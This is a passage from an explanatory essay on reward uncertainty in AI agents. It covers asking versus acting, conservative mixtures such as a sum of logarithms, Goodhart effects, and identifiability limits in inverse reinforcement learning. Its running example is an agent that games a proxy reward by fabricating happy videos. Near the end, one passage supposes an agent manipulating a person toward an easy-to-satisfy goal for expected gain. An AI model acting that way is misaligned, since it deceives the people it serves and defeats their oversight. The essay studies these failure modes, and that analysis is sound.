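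People can find it difficult to compare two whole reward functions, so the method can also ask Alice to set the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues did not test whether real people find this easier. Their simulated human made errors of exactly the kind and frequency that the agent assumed, which favours the method. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as lava or, in D0, the absence of a camera.

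*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses that last limitation by asking about batches of environments that the agent meets after training. The agent chooses one question per batch, and the human answers it separately for each environment. On 12-by-12 grids, the original method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it exactly after 30, 15 or 10 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. The ten updates came from one question answered in ten environments, so the human still had to give ten answers.

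When Liampas introduced new features from batch to batch, the agent needed about 40 updates. It also used a cautious planner that subtracted the reward's variance from its average. While the agent was still very uncertain, this nearly halved the variance but greatly reduced the reward. Liampas calls the extreme case "blindness to success", in which the agent stays where it seems safe instead of pursuing its goal. Here too, a program that knew the true reward answered the agent's questions.

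An agent can also design the situations it asks about. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the agent proposes new environments that should reveal the most about the reward, and the designer then writes a reward function for them. An agent trained on D0 could use the same approach to propose a world with happy people and no cameras. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent uses expected information gain to choose the starting point from which a person gives a complete demonstration. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead selects the feedback with the largest worst-case information gain, so the agent doesn't rely on getting an unusually informative answer.

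For language models, the feedback usually consists of people's choices between two responses. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a common method is to select the pairs about which the reward model is least confident. The survey favours a method based on Fisher information, which measures how much a comparison would help estimate the model's parameters. Neither method removes the need for several candidate rewards. A single model that had learned only R2 could be confident that a fabricated video is better than an unfilmed happy person, and selecting uncertain pairs would then miss this important comparison.

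### When asking beats acting

Information gain measures how much an answer would change the agent's beliefs, whether or not it would change the agent's actions. A question is worth asking if the agent expects the answer to improve its actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Suppose the agent has one plan that suits R1 and another that suits R2, and each is equally likely to be the one the designers want. The right plan is worth 10. If the designers can undo the wrong plan and switch to the right one with a loss of 1, acting at once is worth 9.5 on average. An error-free answer would guarantee 10, so asking is worth at most 0.5. If the wrong plan instead does irreversible harm and is worth −100, acting at once is worth −45 on average, so an agent that cannot ask should do nothing, which is worth 0. An error-free answer is then worth 10, twenty times as much as before.

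If answers are wrong 10% of the time, following a single answer has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The agent should still do nothing, so a single answer has no value on its own, even though it carries 0.53 bits of information. If the agent asks twice and acts only when two independent answers agree, the expected reward is 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

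*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for language models to decide whether to ask the user a question or act at once. The model lists several possible intentions behind a request and weights them. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the expected reward, minus a penalty for asking and answering, exceeds the value of acting at once.

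In household cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when given examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version based on information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR was the only method tested that relied on those corrections and needed fewer clarifications overall. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as they spent more effort on a problem, apparently because they used the extra effort to refine their answers.

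The users in these tests were language models. REVOIR also estimates the benefit of only one question at a time. In the example with irreversible harm and a 10% error rate, it would find no benefit in the first question and so would never reach the second. The penalty for asking is also hard to set, because some questions take a person much longer to judge than others. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) includes that effort when the agent decides what to propose.

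Irreversible actions are even harder to handle when an agent acts many times. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They proved that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

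*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. The mentor demonstrates an action instead of describing a reward, so the agent never has to work out whether the goal is R1 or R2. Both guarantees assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and the agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen. An agent that receives only pixels cannot tell a perfect fabrication from a real recording of a happy person, so it would have no reason to ask.

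## The case for maximising a conservative mixture

When there is nobody to ask, or the answers are too unreliable to act on, an agent can fall back on maximising Armstrong's conservative mixture of the candidate rewards, for example log(R1) + log(R2). Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that it was "more a placeholder than a full method", and offered it as an example to build on.

### What a budget of 100 buys

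Take an agent with a budget of 100. Making one human happy costs 10, and fabricating a video of a happy human costs 0.1. R1 is the number of happy humans, R2 is the number of videos, and fractions are allowed. If the agent spends x on humans and the rest on videos, then

R1 = x / 10 and R2 = (100 − x) / 0.1

An agent that maximises the sum R1 + R2 buys 1,000 videos and makes nobody happy. Each unit of money adds 10 to the sum if spent on videos and 0.1 if spent on humans, however many videos the agent already has. Weighting the two rewards by their probabilities makes little difference, because the agent would spend money on humans only if R1 were more than 99% likely.

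The sum of logarithms gives a different result because it is concave, so each reward has diminishing returns. One more unit of money adds 1/x to the score when spent on humans and 1/(100 − x) when spent on videos. These are equal when x is 50, so the agent pays for 5 happy humans and 500 videos. Maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product R1 × R2. The product is 2,500 for this plan, 900 for a plan with one happy human and 900 videos, and zero for a plan with only videos.

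An agent can also maximise the worst case, meaning the smaller of R1 and R2. It then spends about 99 on humans and 1 on videos, producing about 9.9 of each. This looks like the best result for people when R1 counts happy humans, but the split depends on the units the designers choose. If R1 measured hours of happiness instead, and each happy human contributed 1,000 hours, the same rule would produce 0.9 happy humans and 909 videos.

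Normalisation is meant to remove this dependence on units. One method divides each reward by the most the agent could achieve, here 10 humans or 1,000 videos. But the normalised sum is x/100 + (100 − x)/100, which is 1 for every plan, so the agent is indifferent between them. Raising R1's weight from 49.9% to 50.1% moves the whole budget from videos to humans.

| Objective | Spent on humans | Happy humans | Videos |
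|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 5 | 500 |
| Worst case, raw numbers | about 99 | about 9.9 | about 9.9 |
| Sum, each reward divided by its maximum | anything from 0 to 100 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Worst case, each reward divided by its maximum | 50 | 5 | 500 |

Normalisation stops the agent from choosing videos merely because they are easy to make, but it does not make the agent hedge. Hedging requires a concave or worst-case objective.

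The agent could also toss a coin and buy either 10 happy humans or 1,000 videos, which gives 5 humans and 500 videos on average. The coin toss scores as well as the even split if the agent takes the logarithms of these averages, but it scores minus infinity if the agent averages the logarithms, because each outcome leaves one reward at zero. Only the second calculation ensures that the agent delivers some of both.

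### Each candidate's share equals its weight

The even split is a special case of a general rule. Let candidate i have weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let bᵢ be the part of a budget B that the agent spends on it, at a price of cᵢ per unit. The agent maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ log(bᵢ / cᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ log bᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢ log cᵢ

The last sum is the same for every plan, so prices don't affect how the agent divides its money. Moving a small amount ε from candidate i to candidate j changes the score by about ε(wⱼ/bⱼ − wᵢ/bᵢ). At the best plan no such move helps, so wᵢ/bᵢ must be the same for every candidate. Since the parts add up to B, this means

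bᵢ = wᵢB

Each candidate's share of the budget equals its weight. Gamblers know the same result as Kelly betting. A gambler who bets all her money on a race and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth bets a share on each horse equal to its chance of winning, whatever the odds. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Kelly betting with other rules that maximise an expected logarithm, including Nash bargaining, a rule from economics for dividing the gains from a deal.

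If R1 has a weight of 1%, it receives 1% of the budget. With a budget of 100, that is enough for a tenth of a happy human, which in practice means nobody. With a budget of 100 million, it is enough for 100,000 happy humans, and the rest of the budget produces 990 million videos. The mixture is therefore most attractive for a very powerful agent, because even a small share of such an agent's resources could be enough for everybody alive. If R1 is not on the list of candidate rewards, its weight is zero and it receives nothing, however large the budget is.

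Under this rule, the outcome also depends heavily on where the weights come from. If the agent used probabilities as weights and R1 were 14 bits behind R2, as in the earlier example with 100 labelled videos, a budget of 100 million would yield about 610 happy humans. With 1,000 videos and a gap of 141 bits, it would yield none.

Designers could instead give every candidate the same weight, but then the result depends on how the agent counts candidates. If the list contains R1 and 99 versions of the video reward that differ only in file format or image size, the same videos satisfy all 99, so their weights add up and R1 is back at 1%. If the agent counts those versions as one candidate, R1 gets half the weight. A penalty on redundant candidates, like the one in DivDis, therefore affects how much the mixture gives to people as well as which candidates it includes.

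### Zero points, losses and impossible targets

Changing the units of a reward does not change how the sum of logarithms ranks plans. Counting videos in thousands, for example, subtracts log 1,000 from every plan's score. Moving a reward's zero point, however, can change the ranking. In the budget example, R1 counts only the humans whom the agent makes happy. If five people are already happy and R1 counts them too, the agent spends 25 on humans and 75 on videos. If ten are already happy, it spends everything on videos. If the designers instead regard anything below two happy humans as worthless and start counting from there, the agent spends 60 on humans.

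Nash bargaining has the same feature, and its zero point is what each party would have without a deal. An agent with R1 and R2 has no equally obvious zero point. A natural choice is the outcome if the agent did nothing, but somebody has to estimate that outcome, and a wrong estimate changes the split between R1 and R2.

Negative rewards cause more trouble, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. A reward that subtracts points for each unhappy human might be below zero under every available plan. A candidate can also be stuck at exactly zero. For example, "make the people in these videos happy" fits D0, but all of those people may have died. The logarithm of that reward would then be minus infinity whatever the agent does, so every plan would get the same score. The worst-case rule fails in the same way, since the smallest reward is always zero.

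Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, avoid both problems by transforming each reward x before adding them up:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

The two halves meet smoothly at zero. A gain of 3 counts for about 1.4 and a loss of 3 for about −19, so the agent tries hard to avoid serious losses. The function also preserves the sign of each reward. Smith and his co-authors wanted this because an agent should compare its plans with doing nothing, which they score at zero. A reward stuck at zero adds nothing and no longer blocks the others. In small grid worlds, an agent using this function learned faster than one using an existing threshold-based method.

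However, adding 1 makes the result depend on units again. In the budget example, the agent would pay for about 4.5 happy humans and 550 videos. If R1 counted happy humans in thousands, the agent would spend everything on videos. Smith and colleagues therefore include a scaling factor for each reward, which a designer or a learning method has to set.

A different difficulty arises when a reward is either 1 or 0 and an action can satisfy only one candidate, because the agent cannot divide a single action between candidates. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a case in which the agent draws several actions from the same policy. If the candidates are equally likely, each rewards a different action, and the objective is strictly concave in the number of successes, then an optimal policy is to choose all the rewarded actions equally often.

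Suppose there are two candidate rewards, the agent acts twice, and each action succeeds under only one candidate. Let one success be worth 1 and two successes 1.5. An agent that always takes the same action scores 1.5 under one candidate and 0 under the other, an average of 0.75. An agent that tosses a coin before each action averages 0.875. If two successes were worth 2, both policies would average 1 and variety would bring no benefit. The diminishing value has to apply to the total over several actions, so an agent that makes one irreversible choice cannot hedge this way.

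### Between the average and the worst case

The plain average and the worst case are the two ends of a single family of rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the family for language models trained on human feedback, where the designers may have several conflicting estimates of how good an answer is. Let pᵢ be the probability of candidate reward Rᵢ. The agent then maximises

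−β log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−Rᵢ/β)

The formula describes a contest between the agent and an imaginary adversary, who can shift probability towards the candidates under which the agent does badly. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift, and β sets how steep that penalty is. A very large β prevents almost any shift, so the agent maximises the ordinary average, while a β close to zero lets the adversary shift probability freely, so the agent maximises the worst case.

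In the budget example, with R1 and R2 equally likely, the agent pays for 9.9 happy humans and 14 videos when β is 1. When β is 100, it pays for 5.3 happy humans and 466 videos, close to what the sum of logarithms gives. When β is about 217 or more, it buys only videos. The formula accepts negative rewards, but its results depend on the units of the candidate rewards, so β means little until the designers have normalised them.

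If the possible values of a reward follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to

μ − σ²/2β

Designers who subtract a multiple of the variance are therefore assuming a roughly normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with an example of ten estimates of one answer, eight high and two low. If the high estimates are 10 and the low ones 0, the average is 8. With β at 1, the exact formula gives 1.6, but the variance version gives −0.9, lower than any of the estimates. With β at 10, the two versions nearly agree, at about 7.0 and 7.1. The exact formula suits R1 and R2 better because they disagree completely about a fabricated video.

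This formula is cautious because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives the same expression with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the value of an outcome instead of lowering it. Uncertainty about the reward therefore justifies caution only if there is also a reason to expect the errors to do harm.

Armstrong made a similar point in 2021, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argued that anyone who optimises for the worst case rather than a probability-weighted average needs a reason, and can build that reason into the candidate rewards and average those instead. His model contains ordinary goods, whose values add up; necessities, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the ordinary goods count for nothing; and potential disasters, such as suffering, whose harm grows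 exponentially. The agent knows which variables might belong to each kind, but not which ones do.

Suppose that n of N possible necessities are real. An agent that averages over the possibilities treats losing any one possible necessity as losing n/N of the value of the ordinary goods, so it will accept a small risk for a large enough benefit. An agent that maximises the worst case treats every possible necessity as real. In Armstrong's extreme example, only one of a trillion trillion variables is necessary, but the worst-case agent refuses to risk any of them. If one has already failed, this agent would give up almost all the ordinary goods for a tiny chance of restoring it.

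Armstrong's averaging agent can tolerate some mistakes. A wrong guess about n changes part of the score by a constant factor, which usually does limited damage. But if the designers leave out a necessity, or list a potential disaster as an ordinary good, the agent may sacrifice it without limit.

A reader's comment under *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a situation where planning for the worst case does seem right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid landmines in the places it is most likely to go. The driver can't simply average over possible mine positions, because they depend on how he chooses a route, so he has to plan for the worst distribution of mines. Nobody put the errors in a candidate reward on purpose, but an agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find them anyway. An agent trained on D0 is therefore in a position more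 like the driver's than it first appears, at least if the agent is powerful.

### When committing to one reward is right

In his 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argued that an all-or-nothing choice, which the argument so far treats as a failure, can be the best choice by the standards of both rewards. He imagined a robot that moves along a row of three squares. One reward function, U_L, gives 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other, U_R, does the same for the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to U_L being correct and has no way to learn more, so it goes left and stays there forever.

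An agent that cares only about U_R would choose a robot that commits to the likelier reward, even though this seems unfair to U_R, if it had to approve the robot's policy before knowing which reward that would be. If each reward is equally likely to come out ahead, a robot that commits has a 50% chance of spending every turn on the right square, which gives U_R an average of half a point per turn. A robot that walks back and forth averages only a quarter of a point, because it spends every other turn in the middle and is on the right square one turn in four. The agent would object to commitment only after learning that U_R had lost.

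By this standard, hedging lowers the average reward. If the normalised rewards really are linear and one candidate is 90% likely, committing to it achieves 90% of the maximum on average. Maximising the sum of logarithms splits the budget 90 to 10 and achieves 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. However, it guarantees a tenth of the less likely candidate's maximum instead of nothing.

Armstrong thinks people still fear such outcomes because they know things about their values that the example leaves out. He lists four conditions under which people need not worry too much about Goodhart effects, although the agent should still learn as much as possible about what they want.

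The agent must average over its candidate reward functions instead of maximising the most likely one. In the three-square example the two methods agree, because pursuing one reward takes time away from the other. They choose differently once some plan scores reasonably well on both rewards.

The ideal reward must also be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly low. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. The agent that cared only about U_R accepted commitment because U_R was as likely as its rival to be the favourite, but R1 has no such even chance, since R2 fits D0 at least as well. More generally, if simpler rewards start with higher probabilities, a crude proxy will tend to be more probable than a reward that captures everything people care about. Armstrong suggests making the ideal reward more probable or, as a second-best option, forcing the agent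 to be "fair" between its candidates. The sum of logarithms ensures this fairness only if its weights differ from the biased probabilities.

The candidate reward functions must also be normalised. When there are many, some will be much easier to satisfy than others, and an agent that maximises an average of the raw rewards will focus on those that are easy and not too unlikely. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. He says normalisation solves the problem entirely, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

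Finally, if people's values have diminishing returns, the candidate reward functions must reflect that. Armstrong gives the example of a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, which few people would consider as good as one with both. A small loss of fun might be worth a small gain in friendship, but the same exchange made a million times larger could be a disaster. In the interview, he said that most people have no defined answer to how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that hardly any plausible answer leads to a world without art or without people.

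### How fast returns diminish

Armstrong shows the effect of the last condition by giving the robot slightly diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He also makes later rewards count for less, so that the robot has a definite best plan. The robot then visits both squares infinitely often, however unlikely one of the rewards is, as long as its probability isn't zero.

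A robot that switches squares infinitely often can still take a long time to make its first switch. Ignoring travel time and the discount on later rewards, a robot that gives U_L a probability of 90% first switches to the right square after about 3,000 turns. If the probability is 99%, the first switch comes after about 10⁴² turns. With returns that diminish this slowly, the unlikely reward has practically no effect on the robot's behaviour. The sum of logarithms protects the unlikely reward much better, because it places a high value on the first units of any reward.

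A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* argued that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that using the wrong rate could cause milder versions of the problems that come from ignoring diminishing returns altogether. The agent could average over several possible rates, but the slowest ones would probably dominate. Armstrong replied that the agent should renormalise the rates to prevent this.

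An example suggests that his answer only partly works. Suppose that the value of n happy humans is either √n or ln n, and that the agent could make up to a trillion humans happy. At the maximum, √n is a million and ln n is about 28, so the square root dominates a plain average. Dividing each function by its maximum makes both equal to 1 at that point. But if the number of happy humans then falls by half, the normalised square root loses 29% of its value and the normalised logarithm only 2.5%. The square root still has most of the influence on decisions near the maximum, because those decisions depend on how steeply each function rises, and normalisation equalises only their maximum values.

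The agent also needs to know which way its proxy is likely to fail. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true objective as V + W, where V is a known proxy and W is the unknown error. If every possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite −W, the errors cancel in the average and the agent maximises V as if it had no doubts. In his example, a factory is meant to make nails, but its output is measured in straight pieces of metal. People expect hard optimisation of this measure to reduce the number of real nails, not to produce an even greater surplus of them. This fact alone breaks the symmetry and changes what the agent does, though Armstrong agrees that it is not enough to find the true objective.

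A reader of that post described a case in which the true objective is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y draw on a common pool of 20. At first x is 2 and y is 10, so the true value is 22. Raising x to 10 raises the true value to 30 but empties the pool. Each further unit of x then takes away a unit of y, until x is 20, y is 0 and the true value is 20. An equally weighted mixture of log x and log y would stop at 10 of each and keep the true value at 30, but the agent could only use that mixture if it already knew that y might matter.

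*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes Armstrong's broader claim that uncertainty over objectives overcomes Goodhart's law. Its writer once thought Bayesian reasoning could at least deal with the law's mildest form, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise, but the post withdraws that claim, at least in its full form.

### Gains from trade and opposed rewards

When Armstrong's four conditions don't all hold, the damage depends on how the candidates interact. He adds two squares to the robot's world. One gives 0.7 under U_L and 0.5 under U_R, and the other gives the reverse. With U_L at 50.1%, staying on the left square is worth 0.501 on average, while the first new square is worth 0.6002. The robot therefore goes there and gets at least half of the former maximum under each reward, without having to maximise a logarithm or a worst case. Economists call such benefits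 gains from trade.

In the budget example, there would be gains from trade if happy humans filmed themselves, each producing 50 real videos at no extra cost. Maximising the sum of logarithms would then mean spending the whole budget on humans, which gives 10 happy humans and 500 videos, twice as many happy humans as before and no fewer videos. Normalisation would still be needed, because maximising the plain sum of raw numbers would still mean buying 1,000 fabrications. Ten units of money buy 100 fabrications but only one happy human and 50 real videos.

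Armstrong describes the difference in terms of the Pareto boundary, the set of plans where no change can raise one reward without lowering another. In the original budget example, the boundary is a straight line from 10 happy humans to 1,000 videos. An agent that maximises a weighted sum picks one end or the other, and a small error in the weights can make it pick the wrong one. If the boundary bulges outwards, a plan in the middle can have the highest weighted sum, and small errors in the weights have small effects.

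Interactions can also be harmful. In another version of Armstrong's example, each new square gives 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other. The robot chooses the square that favours U_L, which has an average value of about 0.70, but the result is worse under U_R than if the robot had done nothing. An agent that cared only about U_R would still have accepted the gamble beforehand, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is better than an even chance of 1 or 0. People who think that some futures are worse than extinction may be less willing to accept such gambles.

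In the comments, Armstrong distinguishes rewards that compete for resources from rewards that directly oppose each other. Diminishing returns soften the conflict when rewards only compete for resources, as with happy humans and videos, but they do not solve it when increasing one reward lowers the other. His example of direct opposition is maximising flourishing lives versus negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

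He told AXRP that a reward for making paperclips is easy to combine with a reward for human flourishing, since a large enough universe has room for plenty of both. A reward for extreme suffering is very difficult to combine with one for happiness. In the simplest case, the candidates are h and −h, where h is the amount of happiness. A weighted average is h multiplied by some positive or negative number, so the agent pushes h as far as it can in one direction. The worst-case reward is highest when h is zero. The sum of logarithms is undefined, because h and −h can't both be positive.

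Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that opposed candidates are easy to construct. Suppose somebody has always wanted a high bank balance. Their behaviour fits both "keep the balance high" and "keep the balance high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two candidates reward opposite behaviour. Armstrong replied that a real preference of the second kind should leave traces, such as plans to cash out at that point. Without such traces, he would ignore the second candidate, as scientists ignore the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some date and blue afterwards.

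This reply seems right for the bank balance, where nothing relevant has changed except the length of the blockchain. It helps less when the new situation differs in ways that might matter to people. The agent then has to judge whether a reversal is plausible before it decides which candidates to include in the mixture, and it can't get that judgement from the formula for combining them.

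## The case that such data can never single out the intended reward

Sceptics argue that the agent cannot get that judgement from its data either. Their case starts with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by looking for a reward that would make the behaviour optimal. A reward of 0 in every situation always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good and therefore optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards that fit a given policy, and a constant reward is always among them.

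Researchers still have to exclude constant rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a solver may return one because of how it breaks ties. One remedy is to penalise rewards that make actions nobody demonstrated look optimal. Another is to choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy that the designers know or assume to be much worse. Both remedies add information that the demonstrations don't contain.

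Labels are more useful than behaviour here. If D0 held only happy videos with a reward of 1, the reward function "everything is worth 1" would fit it. A single sad video labelled 0 rules out that function, but not R2.

### What unlimited data leave open

Some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a robot's reward is for cheering somebody up, and its designers add a bonus for walking up to the person, which the robot loses again when it walks away. This is an example of potential shaping:

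R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the robot takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′. Φ is any function of the situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let Φ be 5 next to the person and 0 elsewhere, and let γ be 0.9. Walking up to the person adds 4.5 to the reward, each further step next to them subtracts 0.5, and walking away subtracts 5. For a robot that starts elsewhere, the discounted changes add up to zero whatever it does, so its best plan stays the same.

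According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no method of estimating rewards can tell the two rewards apart, because both would produce exactly the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour also does not determine the reward for anything the expert never encounters. R1 and R2 differ only in such situations.

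*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what cannot be determined about a reward function from several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited. The table simplifies some of the results.

| Data in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
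| The full policy of an expert whose errors follow a known random pattern | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| The exact total reward of each complete history | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; any change to events the agent cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point; any change to events the agent cannot reach |
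| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Changes to impossible events only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; changes to impossible events; sometimes more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because, in the standard model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If one option is better by 1, they might choose it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. Their error rate therefore shows how much better the option is, while error-free choices show only which option is better.

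The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce, and g(R) whatever the designers want to calculate from R. The data are sufficient if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′). Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied pass this test when the goal is to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons fail it. For example, if we know only that someone prefers cake to bread and bread to nothing, we can't work out whether they would prefer bread to a coin toss between cake and nothing.

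Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can be dangerous in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and another gives −99 for A and 100 for B. The action's average reward is ½ under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the probability of A rises to 60%, the average becomes 0.6 under the first and −19.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour in the old environment can give an action any average value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the action's outcome. If the new environment contains situations that were out of reach before, the learned reward for them depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning algorithm.

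Despite these theorems, comparisons that included fabricated videos and unfilmed people would distinguish R1 from R2. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining data sources with different gaps reduces ambiguity, and they suggest using data from several environments. However, they assume that the learning algorithm's model of how people produce the data is exactly right, and they acknowledge that this is rarely true of real people.

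### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

Years before he posed the happy-video example, Armstrong had looked at what happens when the agent does not know how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if

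p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner makes the equation true, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce π. More observation would not help, because the argument already assumes the agent knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the agent then does on the person's behalf, it loses, under some reward, at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

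When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In the second, every action the person takes is what they want at that moment. In the third, the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

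These absurd pairs are simple because they can be built from any pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, and a little extra code turns the policy into any one of the absurd pairs. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

A person who pursues R fairly well can also be described as pursuing −R equally badly. The two descriptions have almost the same length, because turning one into the other takes little code. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot establish whether people want what they seem to pursue or its opposite.

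Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the result about opposite rewards does not depend on it. Both rely on a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest possible code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

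The same split applies to the person who labelled D0. In the earlier example, two of the 100 videos showed actors faking a mood. Under R2, the labeller wants happy-looking videos and made no mistakes, while under R1, the labeller wants happy people and was fooled twice. A third possibility is that the labeller wants people to be sad, was also fooled twice, and gives every video the opposite of the label they intend.

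Looking inside a person's head might help identify their reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls while her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If her brain ran a program with a variable called "card estimate", the first explanation would seem right, but only if the variable meant what its name suggests, which is the symbol grounding problem again. In a talk about the result, Armstrong showed a simple diagram of an agent in which one could swap the labels "knowledge" and "preferences", because both parts connect to the rest in the same way.

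An agent that remains uncertain about the split may also have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it can make a person pursue a goal that is very easy to satisfy, and it assigns a 1% probability to that goal then being what the person really wants. If manipulation is worth 2,000 in that case and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 20. If serving the person's present goals is worth 10, the agent manipulates the person.

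### How Armstrong holds both views

Armstrong co-wrote this result and also proposed that an agent generate R1 from videos. He told AXRP that an agent cannot infer people's values from observations alone, but that it can use their statements as evidence once it has some assumptions about how those statements relate to their values. In his talk, he said that unsupervised learning can never recover an agent's preferences and that some supervision is necessary. The labels in D0 provide some supervision, because the designers tell the agent to treat them as information about the reward.

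The two positions are therefore consistent. The 2017 result concerns picking out one reward from behaviour alone, while the 2022 proposal requires only that R1 appear on a list. But every reward fits some planner, so a complete list would contain every possible reward and be useless. The list has to be kept short, and favouring simple planner-reward pairs could fill it with absurd ones. Armstrong told AXRP that he was not relying on simplicity to make his approach work. He expects the number of possible ways to extend human values to keep growing, but not the number of acceptable ones, and he would be satisfied with any acceptable one.

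### Treating means as ends

A reward that concerns real people can still misrepresent which things they want for their own sake and which they want only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream but worries about her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

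They distinguish the reward r of a situation from its value V\*, which measures how much reward a person can expect from there on, relative to the long-run average. A learned reward r̂ confuses the two if, apart from its scale and zero point, it has the form

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

where β, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures the degree of confusion.

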